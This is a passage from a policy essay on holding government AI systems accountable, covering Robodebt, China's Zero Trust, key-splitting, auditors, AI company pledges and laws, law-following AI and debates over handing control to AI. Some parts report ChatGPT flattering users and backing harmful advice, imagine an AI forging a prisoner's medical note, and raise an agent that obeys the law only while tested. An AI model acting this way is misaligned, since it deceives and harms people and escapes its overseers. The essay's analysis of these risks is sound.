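Robodebt fits her argument less well. Anyone could quickly understand the averaging rule, so its victims depended on lawyers rather than AI experts, and the lawyers at Victoria Legal Aid served them well. Ministers also justified the scheme in a way many voters liked, saying it recovered taxpayers' money from people who had cheated. According to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's summary, the Royal Commission heard evidence that welfare fraud was minuscule, but years of ministers' speeches had given the opposite impression. If most voters dislike the people a system harms, asking officials to justify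 it politically may protect those people less than a court would.

Pamuk accepts that justifications work only if the public pays attention and there are effective ways to punish officials. She also says that ordinary legal accountability suits systems that only apply existing law, and Robodebt was supposed to be one. Her proposal is more convincing for programs like Allegheny's, where no statute specifies how many families officials may wrongly investigate to protect one child.

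The Symantec case suggests that dependence on experts can be harmless. Almost no browser users can read a certificate log, yet the logs protected them because experts at rival organisations could check each other's claims. Pamuk's criticism applies fully when the same vendor builds the system and explains it. A zero-knowledge proof would have the same weakness if only the agency supplied the software for checking it.

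### People who review a program's decisions

Governments often promise that a person will review a program's recommendations. Santoro (2026) argues in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?* that this promise is misleading. By the time the reviewer sees a result, someone else has chosen the program's goals, data and trade-offs. She may approve a thousand individually reasonable recommendations that together move money from poor neighbourhoods to rich ones. Santoro would rather set limits before an agency starts using a system, for example in the vendor's contract. His article is an opinion piece whose main example is an invented city, but the Dutch officials who saw high risk scores without reasons were in much the same position as his reviewer.

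Research on human review is mixed. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 policies and concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require. They tend to trust an algorithm when it is wrong or overrule it when it is right.

Allegheny County provides some of the best evidence on the other side. A technical fault there caused the program to show wrong risk scores for some children. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga et al., 2020) found that call screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though nobody had told them about the fault. Another study, cited by Pamuk, found that the program's recommendations would have produced larger racial disparities if the screeners had trusted them more.

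The screeners had information that the program lacked, because they had spoken to the caller or read notes of the call. They were also free to disagree with the program. A reviewer who sees only the score and has three minutes for each case can do little more than approve it. Even a good reviewer can't easily fix a bad rule. Someone checking the seasonal worker's debt could have corrected it by looking at her payslips, but would have had to do the same for hundreds of thousands of other people.

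### Pooling complaints

A false debt looks like an isolated mistake until five hundred complaints with the same pattern suggest a bad rule. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) proposes that people affected by an AI system report their bad experiences to an organisation that looks for patterns over time and acts when it finds one. The idea comes partly from the American system for reporting vaccine side effects, where a single report proves little but an unusual number of reports about one side effect leads to an investigation.

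Reports can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for. In April 2025 OpenAI changed the model behind ChatGPT, and users complained online that it now flattered them, supported conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication. The company withdrew the change about a week later. But Dai and colleagues point out that this problem was easy to turn into a funny or shocking post. Complaints about a fault that affects only claimants with seasonal jobs are unlikely to spread as widely.

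Rejected job applicants in New York each see only their own rejection, so pooling their information could help. If 2,000 of them told a charity about their applications, the charity could compare the results for men and women without the employers' help. The comparison would be rough, since people who feel mistreated are more likely to report. The charity could still use it to tell the city which companies to inspect, which would have helped a department that had received two complaints in two years.

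The people who suffer most may be the least likely to report it, because they are ill, afraid of the agency or unaware that a computer program was involved. Opponents of a system could submit false reports, but a log number on each decision letter would let the organisation check that a report came from a real case.

Correction depends even more on who receives the reports. OpenAI could reverse its change in a day, and it risked losing customers. Australian volunteers began collecting Robodebt stories on the website #NotMyDebt around the start of 2017. The pattern was soon obvious, but neither the volunteers nor the people who wrote to them could make the department respond, and the scheme continued for almost three years.

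The tribunal's decisions were an even better set of pooled complaints, because an independent member had already examined each case. The Royal Commission recommended that the tribunal's successor publish its important decisions on social security, and that the departments bring them to senior officials' attention. Officials who ignored such a ruling could no longer say they hadn't read it, and lawyers for later recipients could quote it.

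## Who writes the rules and who can switch the checks off?

The Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Communist Party's internal disciplinary bodies built Zero Trust, a system for catching corrupt Chinese officials. Several local governments had shut it down by early 2019, even though it apparently worked. Chen reported at the time, in the South China Morning Post article *Is China's corruption-busting AI system 'Zero Trust' being turned off*, that it had caught 8,721 officials since 2012.

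Zero Trust compared more than 150 central and local government databases. It mapped each official's family and friends and looked for events such as a jump in savings, a new car or a bid for a government contract in a relative's name. It then calculated the chance that the event involved corruption, and alerted the authorities if that chance passed a set level. It could also use satellite images to check whether an official had taken the money for a village road. A researcher admitted that it was bad at explaining its conclusions, so people had to check the alerts.

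To avoid provoking powerful bureaucrats, the designers limited the trial to 30 poor, remote counties and cities, about 1% of China's administrative areas. Even so, Mayang county, Huaihua city and Li county, all in Hunan, switched the system off. A disciplinary official in Ningxiang told Chen that his office was one of the few still using it and was under enormous pressure. In Xiushui county, officials pointed out that no law or regulation authorised a computer to read their databases.

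The officials under scrutiny controlled the data that Zero Trust needed, and their own governments could turn it off. Most of the people it caught kept their jobs and received only a warning or a minor punishment. Much of this account comes from unnamed researchers, who had reason to blame the officials for the project's decline, and the local governments didn't answer Chen's questions. Some of those governments may have had a better reason for turning the system off, such as too many false alerts.

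China kept pursuing the idea. The Standard's *China enlists AI to sniff out corruption in public bidding* describes new guidelines that followed Xi Jinping's call in January 2025 for more anti-corruption tools. In Zhejiang province, AI flagged the tenders for several public projects, and investigators detained Feng Jiang, who managed state-owned assets. He had taken hundreds of thousands of yuan from bidders to bribe the committees that judged their bids. OECD's *AI System Uncovers Corruption in Public Bidding in Zhejiang, China* (2026) records several verified cases of bribery and bid rigging. The story reached the public through a state television documentary, so the authorities chose to publicize this success. Still, a county government would find it much harder to switch off a tool that Xi supports, though Xi himself could do so. Neither account mentions any system that examines the national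 leadership.

### Where the switches are

An official who wanted to disable the checks on the benefits agency could do so in several ways, most of which wouldn't look like sabotage.

A minister who wanted to weaken such a system could start with the rule for what it flags. In the Zero Trust project, disciplinary officials spent many hours labelling unusual records to train the system, so it learned from the kinds of corruption they had already investigated. Whoever sets the alert threshold has similar power. Raising it from a 50% to a 95% chance of wrongdoing would stop most of the alerts, and the minister could still truthfully tell parliament that the system was running.

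If the agency relies on attestation, anyone who obtained the chip manufacturer's signing key could make a false statement about its program look genuine. Engineers can reduce this risk by splitting a key between several bodies. Suppose the secret key is the number s, and the agency, a court, the audit office, parliament and a university will each hold a share. A trusted program picks two random numbers, a and b, and defines a curve:

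f(x) = s + ax + bx²

The first body receives f(1), the second f(2), and so on up to f(5). Any three points fix the curve and therefore reveal s, which is its value at zero. For example, if s = 7, a = 2 and b = 1, the first three shares are 10, 15 and 22, and the holders can recover the key:

s = 3f(1) − 3f(2) + f(3) = 30 − 45 + 22 = 7.

Two shares alone would fit any value of s. (Real systems use enormous numbers and a form of arithmetic that keeps only remainders. They can also let the holders sign together without ever reassembling the key.)

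A higher threshold makes misuse harder but obstruction easier. If all five had to agree, one holder could stop the agency from working. The mathematical guarantee also depends on the five being independent, because a president who appoints the heads of three of them has the key.

Whoever pays the auditor has a less visible kind of control. Under New York's law on hiring software, the employer chooses and pays the auditor, and an auditor who keeps finding embarrassing results may struggle to find clients. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo et al., 2013) provides good experimental evidence from another field, pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the usual system, factories picked and paid their auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned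 the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much the source of payment alone mattered.

Finally, somebody can always amend, suspend or bypass the check. An agency that can seal a new fraud rule and use it a minute later can always prove that it followed its rule. A 30-day notice period would give outsiders time to object, but the agency would need some exception for emergencies, which officials are likely to overuse.

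The effect of suspending a check depends on whom it hurts. The local governments in Hunan lost nothing by switching off Zero Trust. But if the benefits agency's payment system needs a valid log entry to stop a payment, an official who switches off the log also prevents the agency from stopping payments. The agency would then have a strong reason to get the log working again.

### Promises, accords and laws

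The rules for AI companies, many of which the companies wrote themselves, have the same weak points. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company intends to have in place as its models become more dangerous. In February 2026 a new version dropped a pledge to pause development if the safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A serious argument for the change is that a company pausing alone may only be letting a less careful rival overtake it. But people who had relied on the old pledge had no say in the change.

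A law can make such promises partly enforceable. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers of frontier AI to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The developer still writes the framework, though, and may change it as long as it publishes the new version and the reasons for the change.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, and he committed Anthropic to this. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators working inside a company can presumably see far more than those given a finished model for two weeks. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, predicts that evaluators will need more access as models become more sophisticated. It also notes that some evaluators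 are already moving closer to national security bodies, so they may not be well placed to criticise how governments use AI.

The White House accord, which President Trump and six technology companies signed later that month, covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but no court can enforce it. According to the Associated Press, Trump described it as a way for the companies to "self-police".

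The European Commission has much stronger powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from companies that supply general-purpose AI models, test the models, and order a company to fix or withdraw one. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined €1.5 billion.

Two California bills introduced in 2025 dealt with the auditors. SB 813, in its original form, would have let the attorney general license private organisations to certify AI developers, and certified developers would have gained a defence against some lawsuits. Developers could then have looked for the most lenient certifier, as the factories in Gujarat did. AB 1405 would have created a public register of AI auditors and a way for people to report misconduct, a modest measure that might have helped people notice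 auditors who never report problems.

| Constraint | Who checks | Who can punish a breach | Does it cover government's own use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's scaling policy | Mainly the company | No outside body, under the policy itself | No |
| California's SB 53 | The company reports and the state reviews | Attorney general, through the courts | No |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders inside the company | Nobody, beyond bad publicity | No |
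| White House accord | An external auditor | Nobody, in law | No |
| EU powers over general-purpose models | European Commission | European Commission | No, only the supplier |
| SB 813, as introduced | Licensed private certifiers | The certifier, by withdrawing certification | No |
| AB 1405, as introduced | A state register of auditors | The state, against auditors | No |

A claimant at the benefits agency gets almost nothing from any of these. Governments have been quicker to regulate their suppliers than their own use of AI. The EU's AI Act contains separate duties for public authorities that use AI in sensitive areas such as welfare, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027 at the earliest. Each member state may decide how far its own public bodies can be fined, and the Act exempts military and national security systems altogether.

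### When a supplier refuses

A supplier can also limit what a government does. In early 2026 the US Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In response, the government told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and declared the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. OpenAI soon reached its own agreement with the department, which OpenAI said included similar limits.

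By mid-year Trump was saying Anthropic was no longer a national security threat, but RUSI suspects the tensions may have eased only on the surface. The Commerce Department's June order against Anthropic's models also showed how quickly a government can pressure a supplier.

The dispute complicates the advice that governments should buy AI from several companies. Having several suppliers makes one vendor's refusal much less effective, because the government can go to another. This would help a president who wanted an unlawful surveillance system built.

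Even people who liked Anthropic's two exceptions might ask why a company should decide them. *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* makes this objection to the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. The company and a non-profit once asked about 1,000 Americans what it should contain, but the company alone decided how to use their answers, and the article calls such exercises dressed-up "market research". Amodei has said that representative governments might one day contribute, but that legislation is too slow for him to involve them now. He told CBS that he could imagine joint oversight by several elected governments, since a single government might abuse the technology as easily as a single company. The article replies that nobody asked the public whether to build the technology at all. Hall also thought such constitutions weren't enough.

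### AI that refuses unlawful orders

A different approach is to build legal limits into the AI itself. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an AI agent should be loyal to the person or agency it works for, but only within the law. It contrasts this with an "AI henchman", which avoids crimes that would get its boss into trouble but commits others if they help the boss.

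They give the example of a prisoner who will permanently lose some of his sight unless he gets medicine every day for a month. He is rude to a guard, and the warden forges a doctor's note that stops the medicine. In the United States the prisoner could sue the warden for violating his constitutional rights, and the state would probably pay the damages.

If an AI system runs the prison and forges the same note, the prisoner suffers the same injury but has nobody to sue. He can't sue the AI, because the statute allows claims only against a "person". He can't sue the medical staff, because the AI deceived them. The state itself may be immune, and it has no duty to pay damages on an employee's behalf, because no employee forged the note.

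O'Keefe and colleagues therefore want governments to require proof that an AI agent follows the law before letting it do such work, much as armed forces generally turn away people with serious criminal convictions. The law would impose duties on the agent without giving it rights. They also suggest that courts could cancel orders that came from a henchman, and that government agents could refuse to deal with other AI agents that lack a certificate of good behaviour.

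Under O'Keefe and colleagues' proposal, the AI agent reads the law in ordinary language and looks up changes, as a human official would, so nobody has to translate statutes into code as they do with Catala. They care most that the agent obeys constitutional law, the central parts of criminal law, and basic duties not to injure people, and don't insist that it obey every regulation. This would restore some of the protection that Ball and Davidson and colleagues fear losing, since AI agents doing the work of soldiers and clerks might refuse to help a president carry out a coup.

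The case for having the agent follow the law, and not its developer's idea of good behaviour, is that the law comes from legislatures that voters can replace. Courts can also settle disputes about what the law means, while ethics has no equivalent of a court. O'Keefe and colleagues recall that in 2024 Google's Gemini, which the company had tuned to show a range of people, drew racially diverse German soldiers from 1943. Many people concluded that the company was building its employees' politics into its products.

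It is hard to establish that an agent follows the law. If the benefits agency gives one 3,000 test cases and it does nothing unlawful, the agency can be fairly confident, by the same arithmetic as in the election audits, that the agent breaks the law in less than 0.1% of cases. Across 50,000 claims, that could still mean up to 50 unlawful decisions. The calculation also assumes that the agent behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, a critical evaluation of the proposal, Hernandez Delgado (2025) is fairly comfortable with the legal side and compares it to a category in Spanish law. The bigger worry is an agent that obeys the law during tests and breaks it once supervision weakens. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI reliably follow any set of constraints.

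### Soldiers that believe in democracy

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander went further in October 2026, setting out five ways AI might hold positions of control for the good of humans, starting with the weakest, which he called "Kemalist AI".

Like Ball, he fears that a ruler with AI workers and AI soldiers will no longer need anyone's consent. He thinks requiring several people to approve each military order isn't enough, because even if the president, the Speaker of the House and the military chiefs must all agree, they can still share power among themselves. Requiring half the electorate to sign each order with private keys would prevent that, but he doubts that anyone will build such a system. He would therefore make the AI soldiers loyal to democracy itself rather than to any person or group. In his view, a democracy already depends on its soldiers' beliefs, so the main difference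 with AI is that the arrangement would be more final.

His next two proposals give AI a larger role. In one, a constitutional amendment lets an AI run for president, and voters may choose it if they think it more honest and competent than the human candidates. In the other, all citizens train their own AIs to vote and negotiate for them in a direct democracy, and can overrule them at any time. These AIs resemble Hall's delegates, except that Hall wants to start with school boards.

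The name "Kemalist" refers to the Turkish army, which long regarded itself as the guardian of the secular republic founded by Mustafa Kemal Atatürk. The comparison is less comforting than it may sound, because the officers decided for themselves when the republic was in danger. They overthrew elected governments in 1960 and 1980, and after the first coup the new regime hanged the prime minister it had removed. Civilians eventually brought the army under control, partly because officers retire and governments choose their successors, but this also removed a check on President Erdoğan. An AI army with fixed beliefs might never let civilians bring it under control in this way, whether they were would-be dictators or reformers.

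### Who decides what the law means?

An army loyal to democracy and an AI agent that follows the law both need to know what their orders mean in a disputed case. O'Keefe and colleagues consider letting the agent use its own legal judgement, but it might reach a conclusion that no lawyer shares and act on it thousands of times. They find it more appealing for the agent to predict what a court would decide. That prediction would have to ignore the agent's chances of bribing the judge, hiding the evidence or persuading the president to grant a pardon, since none of these would make an act lawful.

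Courts never rule on many of the limits on the executive, so AI agents would often have no ruling to predict. The US president can also issue interpretations of the law that bind the executive branch, usually through the Justice Department. If AI agents accepted these interpretations, a president could make his orders lawful by reinterpreting the law. If they rejected them, they would be overruling an elected president on a question that the constitution may leave to him. O'Keefe and colleagues list this as an open problem, and it may be the hardest one they raise.

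Courts could become too powerful as well. If one district judge's ruling changed the behaviour of every government agent in the country overnight, people would work very hard to get their case in front of the right judge. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest randomly choosing three judges from around the country. Suppose 5% of judges would make a particular bad ruling. Someone who can choose where to sue needs to find only one of them. With a single judge chosen at random, the chance of the bad ruling is 5%. With three, at least two would have to support it, and the chance is

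3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%.

Random selection helps only while most judges are independent. In 2004 Venezuela's legislature, controlled by supporters of President Hugo Chávez, expanded the supreme court from 20 judges to 32 and filled the new seats with allies. An AI agent that predicted the court's decisions would have changed its behaviour as soon as the new judges arrived, while still following the law.

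### When the law itself is the problem

Human officials sometimes do good by disobeying. The American Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 required people in free states to help return those who had escaped from slavery. Some Northern juries wouldn't convict people who had helped them escape, and in Boston in 1851 a crowd rescued Shadrach Minkins from a courtroom. Law-following marshals with no conscience and no fear of crowds would have sent him back. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that law can be unjust and that it partly reflects who holds power. They also think legal systems need some disobedience to develop, so perhaps an agent should not be perfectly obedient. But they can't yet say how much disobedience is right, and an agent that picks which laws to break raises again the question of whose values it follows.

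Giving the AI fixed values avoids this problem but entrenches the views of the people who chose them. People writing a constitution for AI soldiers in 1850 might have included slavery among the property rights to defend, and today's writers are probably making some serious moral error too. Even a harmless-sounding instruction such as "protect free elections" requires them to decide whether prisoners can vote, how much a billionaire may spend on a campaign and whether a region may hold a referendum on leaving. Later generations might want different answers but face an army that still enforces the old ones.

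Constraints that anyone in office can change are no better. The head of state whom Davidson and colleagues fear could make military AI loyal to himself by amending its instructions as easily as by buying a new system. A useful constraint has to be hard for the current ruler to change but possible for the public to change. Constitutions face the same problem. In Sweden, for example, parliament must pass the same constitutional amendment twice, with an election in between. The election gives voters a chance to remove a majority that is trying to entrench itself, and a later majority can repeal an earlier one's amendments.

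The same procedure could govern the rules inside military or administrative AI. The software would need trustworthy evidence that both votes and the election took place. Parliament, the courts and the election authority could each hold part of the key needed to approve a change. This would stop a president from quietly rewriting the instructions, but not a popular party that wins both elections.

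### Should humans stay in control?

Alexander's stronger proposals are part of what he and others call "handoverism", the view that people should look after their own interests but that AI in positions of control may serve those interests well. Handoverism became a subject of public argument in November 2026. According to CIOL's *Dario Amodei Defends Human Control Over AI, Rejects Surrendering Decision-Making to Machines*, Axios had reported that some Anthropic employees thought humanity might eventually need to hand certain decisions to superintelligent systems. Altman and Meta's Alexandr Wang had said publicly that people should stay in control.

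Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* quotes him comparing government by AI to autocracy, whose defenders have claimed since ancient times that it decides faster and better than democracy. He doubts this claim, but says people shouldn't give up self-determination even if it is true. He distinguishes government by AI from using AI to drive a car or design a drug. The benefits agency falls between the two, because paying claims is a task, but deciding which hardships deserve an exception is a small form of governing.

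The computer scientist Boaz Barak makes a broader case for human control in *All Watched Over*, where he compares a kind AI that looks after humanity to a benevolent dictator. He thinks nobody should have a monopoly on intelligence, whether a government, a company that cares about safety or the AI itself. He accepts that AI poses real risks and supports training limits into models, but he doesn't think a model's good character can replace the democratic process. In his view, the United States has lasted 250 years because of its checks and balances rather than the virtue of its presidents. He also warns that governments have often used real threats to justify taking away freedom. Soviet spies were in America during the McCarthy period, and the National Security Agency was dealing with actual terrorists when Edward Snowden exposed its surveillance.

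Barak's essay is stronger on the goal than on how to reach it. He admits that AI is getting bigger and more expensive, and that power could become concentrated by default. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, summarises a later post in which Barak proposes using AI to monitor other AI and keeping trustworthy systems ahead of dangerous ones. Barak says there that the current path won't achieve this. Mowshowitz agrees and adds that it would require a cap on the speed of progress, which nobody knows how to impose. He thinks the AI companies know that handing over control is a bad answer but don't have a better one. The only sound plan he knows of is not to build superintelligent AI.

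Control could also pass to AI without a formal decision. *Types of Handoff to AIs*, a 2026 post by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, compares this to a child king who trusts his grand vizier. The king's word is still law, but anyone who wants to know whether the kingdom will go to war should study the vizier. A minister who approves whatever her software recommends is in a similar position to the king. *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* argues that people should keep their own decision-making institutions running because AI might later hand decisions back. The benefits agency that let its last experienced caseworker retire would struggle to resume making its own decisions.

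### Dividing control

Some writers expect governments to take control of advanced AI whether or not anyone thinks they should. Leicht argues in *Locked Down* that models capable of serious cyberattacks threaten the state's monopoly on force, and that states have always moved to protect that monopoly. States failed to contain the printing press, but AI depends on huge data centres and scarce chips that a modern government can find and control. A government could also use the best AI to watch for competitors and keep its lead.

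Leicht observes that this has begun in the United States largely without legislation. Officials tell AI companies that they would like a say in important decisions, and the companies agree, partly because they fear something worse and partly because their own products alarm them. This informal arrangement is hard to challenge because there is no published rule to test in court and no vote to reverse.

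He thinks the security risks are real, so he accepts government involvement, but he wants control shared between civilian agencies and the intelligence services, between the legislature and the executive, and between the government and independent bodies. This partly answers Alexander's objection that three office-holders could divide power among themselves. Three people can conspire much more easily than a parliament, several agencies and a group of outside laboratories, especially if the members of those bodies change at different times.

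These bodies can do little without tools of their own. Fisher's *Liberty by Design* warns that automating the army and the executive without strengthening the checks on them could give leaders so much power that people never regain their freedom. It advises designing the system on the assumption that voters will one day elect a would-be tyrant. A court reviewing a decision by government AI would need access to the same model, the original records and experts who don't work for the vendor. A parliamentary committee would need its own budget for this, because a minister who funds its computers could withdraw the money.

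Divided control slows decisions, which can cause harm. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that strict requirements could stop governments from adopting useful AI, and that rival states may not wait. Five keyholders may take a week to approve an urgent correction while thousands of people go without their benefits. Governments can limit the damage by requiring broad agreement to expand an AI system's powers but letting a single court or auditor pause them. The benefits agency could then stop wrongly withholding money within an hour, but would need several signatures to start withholding it from anyone else.
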